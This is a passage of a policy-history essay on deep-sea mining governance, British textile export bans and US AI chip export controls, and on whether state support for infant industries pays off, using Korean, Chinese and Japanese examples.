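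The episode is deservedly a favourite of people who teach negotiation, because the model gave opponents a common way to test proposals. But metal prices were among the model's inputs, so the delegates could not use it to predict whether there would be an industry to tax. Robinson notes that by 1980 engineers had largely settled that deep-sea mining was possible, while its economics had become more doubtful. The delegates reached a sophisticated agreement about mining profits, but investors then declined to build the mines.

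### The American refusal and the 1994 Agreement

In 1980, before the conference had finished, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which let the government license American companies to mine beyond national jurisdiction. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes the act as an interim framework for the years of negotiation.

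Ronald Reagan took office the next year and ordered a review of the draft treaty. In January 1982 he listed what would have to change. He objected to the limits on production, the forced transfer of private technology and a Council in which the United States would lack influence to match its interests. He also objected to the review conference, because its amendments could bind the country without the Senate's approval. The other delegations offered some concessions, but not enough for him. On 30 April the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and did not sign it, and neither Britain nor West Germany signed.

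Developing countries had expected the Convention to protect them because a state had to accept all of it, so a naval power that wanted secure passage through straits would have to accept the mining rules too. In March 1983, Reagan announced that the United States would follow the Convention's navigation rules as existing customary law, and he proclaimed a 200-mile exclusive economic zone. This secured most of what his navy and coastal industries wanted without accepting the mining rules in Part XI.

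By the end of 1993 sixty countries had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Almost all of them were developing countries, which would have to pay for the Authority themselves if the industrial states stayed out. Support for central planning had also collapsed along with the Soviet Union, and no one still expected mining to begin soon. An agreement of July 1994 was formally about the "implementation" of Part XI, but in effect it rewrote Part XI by providing that one article after another "shall not apply".

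Ordinary trade rules against subsidies replaced the production ceiling. Technology transfer was no longer compulsory, so the Enterprise would have to buy technology on the open market. Member states no longer had to pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and it could start only through joint ventures. The review conference lost its power to impose amendments. The detailed royalty schedule that the MIT model had helped to settle and the fixed annual fee of $1 million were both dropped. The largest economy gained a guaranteed seat on the Council, and a majority within any one of several groups of states could now block a Council decision. The common heritage principle, the Authority and the reserved sites remained.

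This met nearly all of Reagan's complaints. Germany joined the Convention that year, and Britain in 1997. President Clinton signed the Agreement and sent it to the Senate with the Convention, but the Senate has never approved either.

### Nauru and the two-year clause

The industrial states worried that the Authority might block mining by never finishing its regulations, so they put a deadline into the 1994 Agreement. When a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract asks for the rules, the Council has two years to complete them. If it misses that deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" an application on the basis of whatever rules exist.

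In June 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, used this clause. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Earlier applicants had surveyed NORI's sites and given them up under the site-banking rule, which reserved them for the Enterprise or developing countries. The Enterprise never came into operation, and a developing country could apply with a foreign-owned company. The rule created a bank of surveyed sites, as its drafters intended, and a Canadian company then used some of them.

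The two years ran out in July 2023 without a set of rules. The governments disagreed about what the clause obliged them to do, because to "consider" an application might include turning it down. They kept negotiating, and by July 2025 the Council had finished a line-by-line reading of 107 draft regulations but was still far from agreement (Bottollier-Depois, 2025, *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*).

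### Two permits for the same seabed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up seabed mining permits in US waters and beyond. The Metals Company turned from the Authority to the US government and applied through an American subsidiary under the act of 1980. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the act, began to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The subsidiary then filed a new application that enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. Legal 500 reports that parts of that area overlap with areas for which the company's Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority.

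The Metals Company expects a decision from NOAA by mid-December 2026, according to a Reuters report of 9 November carried in Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA had earlier expected to decide by the end of October. Although the headline calls this a permit decision, PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that NOAA is deciding whether to certify the application, which would only move it into environmental review. After certification, the agency must publish an environmental impact statement, take comments and then rule on the permit itself. In May, The Metals Company's *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance* (2026) gave the end of March 2027 as the expected finish.

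The administration has made clear that it wants to approve mining. Van Dyke, who supports the industry, reports approvingly in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* that a NOAA official told a conference in Japan the agency would issue its first mining permit within twelve months. It is odd to promise a permit before the review that should decide whether to grant one. Two conservation groups have sued over NOAA's certification of a separate exploration application from the same company. One of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, alleges in its statement *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that the agency withheld the relevant documents from the public.

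The Authority's members met in Kingston from 13 to 31 July 2026 and again failed to finish the mining rules. The talks will probably continue into 2027, according to *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) from RIFS, a Potsdam institute whose researchers have followed them for a decade. The same paper lists the Enterprise as "still in development", 44 years after the Convention created it. According to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules* (2026), the members all supported the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining in the Area. They were much more divided over how to use it. Some want the rules finished quickly so that mining can start. More than 45 countries want a moratorium until scientists understand the damage, as blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports. The members also postponed, once again, an overdue review of the Authority's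 performance.

They are also unsure how to treat a contractor whose parent company has applied elsewhere. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission has been investigating whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries broke their contracts when their parent applied to Washington, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). The subsidiaries took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the court the Convention provides for such disputes. In July the Chamber ordered the Authority to give them due process, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026). It had not yet ruled on the dispute itself. Within days the Council had extended the exploration contract of NORI, one of the subsidiaries, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026), which uses the Nauruan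 name for Nauru.

One corporate group is asking the United States for a permit that the Authority's members consider unlawful, while going to court to defend its rights under the Authority's contracts. Doing both is a sensible hedge, but it also suggests that the group does not regard an American permit as a full substitute for international title.

### Did the rules fail, or did they prevent a scramble?

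Part XI looks like a failure. Negotiators accepted a forecast that their own experts could have corrected, and spent years negotiating how to divide revenue that never arrived. The terms they chose led the United States, which had the most advanced companies, to reject the treaty. When negotiators removed those terms twelve years later, the United States still did not join, and it is now preparing to issue mining permits on its own.

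The defence of the rules is that no state has claimed any part of the Area as territory. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), and the holders include state bodies or companies from China, Russia, India, Japan and several European countries. Rivals that agree on little else have all applied to the same body, which is more orderly than what happened on the continental shelf after 1945.

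Without the rules, there would probably still have been no scramble to mine the deep seabed. The American act of 1980 gave American companies a domestic route that avoided Part XI for more than four decades. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, but nobody went on to mine, which suggests that cost was a bigger obstacle than the treaty. The evidence is imperfect, because a company that must borrow a billion dollars wants title that other countries will recognise, and the Convention denied this to companies using the American route. Lockheed Martin, which kept two of the licences, gave this reason when it urged the Senate to approve the Convention in 2012. The rules probably added to the financial risk of a business that was already unattractive.

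The economics may still be poor. A stock promotion of November 2026 valued the opportunity at $16 trillion. PJ Media, which supports the project, notes that the figure comes from a 2019 estimate for a whole region of the Pacific, and that an investor can learn little from the price of metal on the seabed about the cost of delivering it to a factory. Mero's tonnages had the same weakness. On 19 November the US government auctioned exploration leases on more than 31 million acres off American Samoa, in US waters where the Authority has no jurisdiction. Two companies took part, and one won with a bid of $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026). That is far below the $6 billion a year Pardo had expected, though exploration rights in an unproven area are worth much less than a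 working mine.

It seems more likely that cost kept miners off the seabed and that Part XI shaped how states behaved while they waited. It gave them a common procedure for reserving sites and a shared belief that the Area is not open to whoever arrives first. Both have some value, but they remain untested because no one has yet run a profitable mine there.

If NOAA does issue a permit, the Authority has no ships to stop the work. Its members have more power on land. The Metals Company says it is looking to secure existing processing plants overseas or develop new ones in the United States. Any member state hosting a plant has promised not to recognise title to minerals gained outside the Convention. Its decision whether to turn the cargo away will show more about the strength of the common heritage principle than another declaration from the Authority would.

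## Can a leading state keep a new manufacturing technology to itself?

Governments wrote rules for deep seabed mining before anyone was doing it, whereas British textile machinery was already running, and making some of its owners rich, when Parliament tried to keep it from foreigners. Other countries had not yet mechanised their industry, and Britain hoped to delay them. The United States is now attempting something similar with advanced AI chips.

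### The British bans

A British law of 1719 forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or any other rival country and penalized anyone who enticed them to leave. The main worry was losing iron founders and watchmakers, according to a history from the publisher Grove Atlantic. There were few reliable textbooks or journals on manufacturing, so the best way to steal a technique was to bribe a skilled workman to leave his employer. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, did this for the French government for several decades and also obtained samples of English tools and products. Britain responded with a series of Acts of Parliament, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*.

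From 1774 the bans covered textile machinery as well as people. By 1786 they also covered equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods, and in 1799 Parliament set penalties for enticing coal miners abroad (Jeremy 1977, *Damming the Flood*).

The Board of Trade played a major part in coordinating enforcement. Jeremy studied its records and found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article, describes how smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. If customs officers seized one machine in ten, for example, a fair premium would be about a tenth of the machine's value, and the ban would work like a modest export tax.

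Britain also had few ways to identify lawbreakers once they were abroad. One exception was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

Skilled workers could lie about their trade to get out of England. Jeremy found few documented cases of perjury, but one cutler, Samuel Mearbeck, wrote to his mother that American customs officers in Boston had asked how he got out with his tools without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line from the poet Samuel Butler, to the effect that whoever imposes an oath is responsible for it.

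### What Samuel Slater brought to Rhode Island

In 1783 Samuel Slater became an apprentice to Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered spinning frame had transformed the cotton industry. Slater stayed for six and a half years. According to WEHD's *Samuel Slater*, he decided to leave after learning that Pennsylvania's legislature had granted £100 to the inventor of a carding machine, which combs raw cotton for spinning. He sailed on 1 September 1789, pretending to be a farmer and carrying no drawings.

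He found work at a New York cotton factory within four days of landing, but soon left because it had little water power and poor machines. In December he wrote to Moses Brown, a Providence merchant who was trying to spin cotton by water power. According to City Journal, Brown already owned a spinning frame built under the instruction of two Scotsmen who had seen Arkwright's system. So a version of the design had reached Rhode Island before Slater did, but Brown could not make it work. According to the Rhode Island Historical Society, Brown told Slater that he had nobody "acquainted with water-frame spinning" and offered him all the profits.

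The frame draws a loose strand of cotton through several pairs of rollers, each turning faster than the last. If the final pair turns five times as fast as the first, the strand comes out five times as long and a fifth as thick, and a spindle then twists it into yarn. The distance between the rollers has to suit the length of the fibres. If the rollers are too close together, two pairs grip the same fibre and snap it, and if they are too far apart, the fibres drift and the yarn comes out lumpy. The frame also needs an even strand, which depends on the carding machine. A visitor touring a mill could see the rollers and spindles but would not learn how to tell from a bad thread which part needed adjusting.

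Economists and historians call this tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. Slater had spent more than six years acquiring it. When he reached Pawtucket in January 1790, he found Brown's machinery in disarray and told him to start again. According to the University of Houston, Slater then built a sturdy American version of Arkwright's mill, not the original that some have claimed he built.

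Slater depended on local craftsmen, including the ironworker Oziel Wilkinson. In the traditional account, the carding machine caused the most trouble because its wire teeth, made by another American, were at the wrong angle and the cotton rolled up on them. The mill produced its first yarn in December 1790, eleven months after Slater arrived.

Other countries had the same difficulty. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that buying machines or learning the designs was often not enough without experienced engineers and workers. France had inventors such as Jacques de Vaucanson, who around 1750 built a lathe with a slide rest, a device that holds the cutting tool steady, some forty years before Henry Maudslay did in England. But Britain had many more mechanics who could build and repair such machines.

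### Did the bans delay anyone, and did Britain gain?

Slater's voyage proves that the technology leaked, and it is often cited as proof that export bans do not work. But it does not show whether the bans delayed American industry or whether any delay benefited Britain, and the evidence on both questions is much weaker.

Slater spun his first yarn 21 years after Arkwright patented his frame in 1769, but the law did not cause all of that delay. The two countries were at war for eight of those years, and the shortage of tacit skill would have slowed copying even if Britain had allowed everyone to leave. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy studied the Philadelphia region and concluded that market forces, technical constraints and efforts to encourage or discourage the transfer all affected its timing. Measuring the delay due to the bans would require knowing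 when Americans would have spun cotton by water power without them, which might have been 1780 or 1789.

Delaying the technology's spread abroad also did not benefit everyone in Britain. Cotton manufacturers faced fewer foreign competitors, but machine makers lost customers, and skilled workers lost the chance of better wages overseas. Britain dominated the world's cotton trade while the bans were in force, but it probably would have done so without them, because it had a large head start and an unusual number of good mechanics.

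### The quarrel over repeal

By the 1820s manufacturers disagreed about the export bans. Many cotton manufacturers, including some in Manchester who otherwise favoured free trade, wanted to keep machines at home because they expected foreigners with the same machines and cheaper labour to take their markets. Machine makers wanted to sell abroad. According to Grace's Guide, industrialists who opposed the bans also argued that the bans would push other countries to develop their own machinery.

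A parliamentary committee took evidence in 1824, and Parliament repealed the restrictions on emigration that year. It kept the ban on exporting machinery, though the Board of Trade considered applications for exceptions. The compromise was awkward because a mechanic could now legally go to France and build the machine that his employer could not legally ship there.

As the blog post on Jeremy's article describes, the important knowledge was also moving from individual artisans to small specialised teams and then to machine tools, which could cut metal parts accurately without a master craftsman. The policy did not adapt to the growing importance of blueprints and hardware. Parliament repealed the machinery ban in 1843, after another inquiry in 1841.

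### What the American controls cover

In October 2022 the US government began restricting sales to China of advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules a year later. The revision closed a loophole by requiring a licence for sales to companies with a Chinese parent company, wherever they were located, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. The rules are a form of input control, like the attempt in the 1940s to buy up the world's uranium, but the input is a manufactured product that improves every year or two.

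The rules have changed direction several times since then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, summarised in Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of closed models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

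In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms the next month. Officials would consider each application individually instead of presuming refusal. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) had to be below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are over the limit. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not delay orders from American customers, and could ship to China no more than half as many chips as they shipped within the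 United States.

In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting time on chips in other countries' data centres, which the controls did not prevent. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, or group of linked data centres, that will give such companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 750 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements, and it formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

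A day later Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and similar chips to China, but did not explain why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in the previous quarter.

### Smuggling, renting and Chinese production

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) contains the most careful public estimate of chip smuggling into China. It measures the smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch estimates a total of between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. The median would be roughly a third of all China's computing power.

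Trade statistics provide another sign. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Ordinary bookkeeping can produce gaps like this, but few are this large.

The alleged methods of evading US export controls resemble those that British customs officers once faced. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports charges against three people from the American server maker Super Micro over at least $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors accuse them of using fake equipment to deceive an inspector. By November 2026 the US government had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under criminal investigation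 but faces no charges and says it complies with the law.

Renting may now matter more than smuggling. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The smuggling figure is far below Epoch's estimate for 2025, perhaps partly because the total is growing. The total is also uncertain. Two analysts in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used different methods and got 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but claimed only to be within an order of magnitude.

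China's own chips are still a poor substitute. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The immediate limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, controls on chipmaking equipment are also a limit because they have left SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, on an older production process.

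The Chinese government nevertheless turned down much of what it could legally have bought. About 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved their import. A Georgetown University researcher said in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia's halt. Beijing wants its technology companies to buy Chinese processors. American controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, roughly the result that opponents of Britain's bans had warned about.

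### What a lag in months can show

People often judge the controls by how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. In January 2026 Epoch put the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A few months earlier it had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the frontier. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two estimates do not quite agree, and both are old for such a fast-moving field. Still, both suggest that the gap was far shorter than the two decades between Arkwright's patent and Slater's yarn.

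The gap does not measure what the controls achieved, just as those 21 years do not measure the effect of Britain's bans. The controls added the difference between the actual lag and the lag there would have been without them, and only the actual lag can be observed. A seven-month lag means the controls added two months if Chinese developers would otherwise have been five months behind, but nine months if they would otherwise have been two months ahead.

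*L* is also not the lag that controls would produce if they worked as intended. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of leading Chinese open-weight models. The study found numerical patterns suggesting that developers had trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. If that is right, the performance of some of China's best models reflects what developers can do with smuggled or rented chips.

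Controls can also hurt developers even when the lag is short. A developer can learn a lot from a rival's published research and from its models' answers, and can concentrate scarce chips on one good model. But the shortage may still limit the developer in other ways. The Hudson Institute points out that computing power also determines how many experiments a company can run and how widely it can deploy a model. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips will serve far fewer customers, even if its model is almost as good.

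### Are chips easier to control than spinning machines?

The best argument that AI chips are easier to control than spinning machinery is that they are harder to copy. One spinning frame and one man like Slater could start an industry, because the frame served as a pattern for more and an American carpenter and ironworker could make the parts. The owner of a smuggled H200 chip can't make another without a chip factory full of equipment from specialised suppliers in several countries. Much of the skill lies in those suppliers' own workforces, and it is more than one person could memorise and take abroad.

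Smuggled chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so smugglers have to keep smuggling new ones. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. And the United States has far more power over foreign firms than Georgian Britain had, since many of them follow American rules for fear of the penalties.

However, chips are easier to hide than heavy machinery and worth far more for their weight. Their owners can also rent them out over the internet, so a Chinese company can use a chip that never leaves Malaysia, whereas a cotton manufacturer in Philadelphia could not spin thread remotely in a Lancashire mill. The November rule is meant to address this, but officials now have to establish who owns the customers of data centres all over the world. The models trained on these chips are even harder to contain, because anyone who downloads a model's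 weights has the model, while a country that bought English cloth did not get the spinning frame.

China can also retaliate in a way that the young United States could not. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment, and banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024. It has suspended the ban as part of a trade truce but could restore it.

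The controls on chipmaking equipment look stronger than the controls on chips. They deny China the means of making more chips, and Huawei's low output suggests that they are working. Britain failed to deny its rivals the means of production once Slater and others like him had left. The chip controls have probably raised Chinese companies' costs and limited their scale, but smuggled chips made up perhaps a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025.

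Both sets of controls also depend on American companies putting up with them. Analysts at the bank Jefferies thought the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. Nvidia replied that its backlog of orders was so large that it would lose nothing overall. Britain's machine makers won their case in the early 1840s, after several years of depressed trade at home. If Nvidia's backlog disappears, its case for selling to China will probably get more sympathy too.

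## When does a government succeed in building an industry ahead of the market?

A country that cannot buy a technology, or does not want to depend on the seller, can try to build its own industry. The new industry will usually lose money at first, because foreign producers have had years of practice. Whether the attempt was worthwhile depends on what happens after the losses stop.

### The infant-industry argument and its test

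Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, argued for protecting new industries in his 1791 report to Congress on manufactures. His opponents held that investors would move into manufacturing by themselves once it paid. Hamilton answered that people stick to trades they know, that established foreign producers already offered better goods at lower prices, and that some foreign governments paid their exporters to undersell newcomers. Protection might raise prices for a while, but he expected competition among American manufacturers to eventually bring them below the price of imports. He also wanted the United States to make its own essential supplies for defense, because it had run short of them during the War of Independence.

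The German economist Friedrich List developed the argument in 1841. He wrote that a nation "must sacrifice some present advantages in order to insure to itself future ones", in a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Friedrich List and Manufacturing Power*. He wanted tariffs around the German states but free trade among them, according to the summary published with his *Excerpt from National System of Political Economy*.

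Private investors can be reluctant to fund an industry's early losses even when it would eventually be profitable. Economists usually explain this reluctance by the way learning spreads between firms. A company that spends years working out how to make something also teaches its rivals, who hire its engineers and copy its methods, so it bears the whole cost and keeps only part of the benefit. Melitz (2005), in *When and how should infant industries be protected?*, traces this point to John Stuart Mill, who added that protection must be temporary and that the industry must eventually survive without it. The economist Charles Francis Bastable later added that the industry's total benefits must exceed the total cost of protecting it. Together these conditions make up the Mill–Bastable test.

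An industry can pass Mill's half and fail Bastable's. Suppose that protection costs 10 a year for eight years and that the industry then stands alone and yields 12 a year. At 5 per cent interest, the costs are worth this much today:

*10 × (1 − 1.05⁻⁸) ÷ 0.05 = 64.6*

If the gains last forever, they are worth:

*(12 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 1.05⁸ = 162.4*

In that case, the protection was an excellent investment. But if a new technology makes the industry obsolete after four years of gains, those gains are worth only 28.8, less than half the cost of the protection. The gains have to last about ten and a half years for the protection to break even.

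The gains also shrink if the industry would have appeared anyway. If private firms would have built it without help four years after the protection ended, the government can take credit only for those four years, and the answer is again 28.8. This second case is much harder to detect because the industry still exists and looks like a success.

Melitz also compares production subsidies, tariffs and import quotas. A subsidy is normally best, since it helps the producer without making consumers pay more. In his model, if interest is small enough to ignore, the right subsidy at any moment is the difference between the industry's present cost and its cost once it matures. A product that costs 100 now and will eventually cost 60 deserves a subsidy of 40, which should fall to 10 by the time the cost is 70. But a government seldom knows the final cost, and firms will lobby against each cut. A quota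 has the advantage that its effect shrinks without anyone changing it, because people want fewer imports as domestic goods get cheaper. A tariff keeps imports more expensive until the government lowers it.

### Can temporary protection create a lasting industry?

It is hard to tell whether protection has ever passed even Mill's half of the test, because governments choose which industries to protect and usually protect them across the whole country, which leaves nothing to compare them with. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) finds a comparison in the Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815, when France tried to keep British goods off the European continent. Smugglers and neutral traders soon found detours, which greatly lengthened the journey from London to northern France but changed the routes to southern France much less. Northern cotton spinners therefore got more protection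 from British yarn than southern ones did, although no official had chosen them for it.

In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain about 18,000. When the blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London, and British law still forbade the export of the machines. Juhász compared how many mechanical spindles each French region had before and after the wars, and found that the better-protected regions had added many more. An earlier version of her paper, Juhász (2015), found that each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. A jenny wore out in about ten years, so old equipment cannot explain why the difference lasted. The better-protected regions also had higher industrial output per person, but only until the second half of the nineteenth century.

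This is good evidence that a temporary advantage can decide where an industry settles, but weaker evidence that French mills could have survived free trade, because tariffs still separated the French and British cotton markets after the wars. Juhász points out that French cotton exports rose substantially, even relative to Britain's, so at least some mills could sell abroad. She does not claim that the protection was worth what it cost, and she warns that her results do not justify protecting industries in similar settings.

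South Korea is a better guide to deliberate policy. In 1969 President Nixon told America's Asian allies to expect less direct military help. South Korea had no arms industry and faced a well-armed North. In January 1973 its president, Park Chung-hee, began a drive to build six heavy industries: steel, other metals, ships, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The World Bank had helped to block a Korean steel mill in 1969, on the grounds that the country had no comparative advantage in steel. Park's government directed "policy loans" to the chosen industries at rates averaging five percentage points below ordinary ones, cut their taxes and let them import materials free of most duties. The drive ended soon after Park's assassination in 1979.

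In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) compared the targeted industries with other Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. Relative to the others, the targeted industries more than doubled their output and raised output per worker by over 15 per cent. They were also ten percentage points more likely to become internationally competitive exporters. Firms that supplied them gained little, but industries that bought their steel, chemicals and parts also grew. Those buyers' exports improved most in the 1980s, after the drive had ended, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed much of the policy's effect.

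Lane's method assumes that the two groups of industries would have kept moving in parallel without the policy. That may not hold, because Park's planners copied much of their list from Japan, which had already been through the same stage. Lane partly deals with this by also comparing Korean industries with the same industries in other countries, and the result holds up. Copying Japan also meant that Park's government did not have to guess which technologies would work. It backed these industries before Korea's bankers would, but long after Japan had built its own.

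### Does the industry repay the cost?

Lane acknowledges that the Korean drive had a cost he could not account for. His study therefore supports Mill's half of the test but does not settle Bastable's. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) tries to measure the cost in the case of Chinese shipbuilding. At the start of the century, China built less than a tenth of the world's ships. The government named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its five-year plan for 2006 to 2010, and within a few years China was the largest producer.

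China did not publish what it spent on shipbuilding subsidies, so Barwick and colleagues estimated the amount from how much Chinese firms' costs of entering the business, expanding their yards and building ships fell after the policy began. This method may count other cost reductions as subsidies, but no better data exist. Their estimate was 624 billion yuan, or about $91 billion, between 2006 and 2013. More than two-thirds of it helped new firms enter, for example through cheap land. They then built a model of the world industry and ran it with and without the subsidies.

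China's shipbuilding policy raised its share of the world market by about 40 per cent. About 70 per cent of the extra Chinese output replaced ships that Japan and South Korea would otherwise have built. But for every 100 yuan of subsidy, Chinese shipbuilders earned only 18 yuan of extra profit over the long run. Much of the money attracted small, inefficient yards that stood idle when demand fell after the financial crisis.

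Some kinds of support were much less wasteful than others. Used alone, investment subsidies returned 74 yuan per 100 spent, production subsidies 50 and entry subsidies 32. Spending in the slump after 2008 would have returned 70, compared with 38 in the boom before it, because yards can expand more cheaply when they are idle. The government paid out 90 per cent of the money in the boom. Later it restricted help to a "White List" of approved firms. The idea was sound, but only 31 of the 56 firms on the list were among the 56 most profitable in the model, and the list favoured state-owned yards. The best design that Barwick and colleagues tried returned 75. It supported only efficient firms, and only temporarily, with three to five years found to be the best length.

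Even that design returned less than it cost, probably because learning did not spread across the industry. Such learning is the main justification for protecting an infant industry, and Barwick and colleagues found no sign of it. Lane found some evidence of it in Korea, which he calls cursory. China may also have wanted benefits other than shipbuilders' profit. The larger fleet cut freight rates by about 6 per cent and raised China's trade by about 5 per cent, and the same state-owned yards built warships. Barwick and colleagues did not estimate the value of the extra trade, so it is unclear whether these benefits covered the loss. In a related paper, *Industrial Policy*, they describe the shipbuilding programmes of Europe, Japan, South Korea and China as mixed successes, certainly for welfare and sometimes even for growth.

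### Four bets on computing

Cotton, steel and ships already had customers and working factories somewhere when these governments stepped in. Computing in the 1970s and 1980s is closer to governing ahead of the market. Four programmes started from the correct forecast that computers would matter a great deal to national power.

| Programme | Aim | Money | Technical bet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
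| Japan's VLSI project, 1976–1980 | Match the chips that IBM was expected to build | About 70 billion yen, some 40 per cent of it public | Finer circuits on silicon | Japanese firms led the memory-chip market in the 1980s |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | Computers that could reason and use ordinary language | About 54 billion yen of public money | Logic programming on special parallel machines | Working prototypes and almost no buyers |
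| US Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence for the armed forces | About $1 billion of public money | Expert systems on new parallel hardware | Useful components, but no machine intelligence |
| Brazil's protected computer market, 1970s–1992 | Independence from foreign computer makers | No fixed budget; buyers paid through higher prices | Small computers built by Brazilian-owned firms | Skilled engineers and a local industry, but expensive machines |

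Japan's trade ministry persuaded five rival companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, to share a laboratory for very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting a great many transistors on one chip. Its researchers worked on problems all five shared, such as printing finer patterns and making purer silicon, while each company designed its products separately. The planners feared a new line of IBM computers that IBM had already abandoned in 1975. They also put much of their effort into drawing circuits with beams of electrons, but the industry kept using light. Neither mistake did much harm, because every chipmaker needed finer circuits whatever IBM did, and the project had also encouraged Nikon and Canon to develop machines that print circuits with light.

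It is hard to say how much of Japan's success was due to the project. The five companies were already strong, and Japan's state telephone company was a large customer with its own chip programme. The lead also ended when South Korean firms overtook the Japanese in memory chips during the 1990s. A lead of ten to fifteen years would be just about long enough to break even in the example above.

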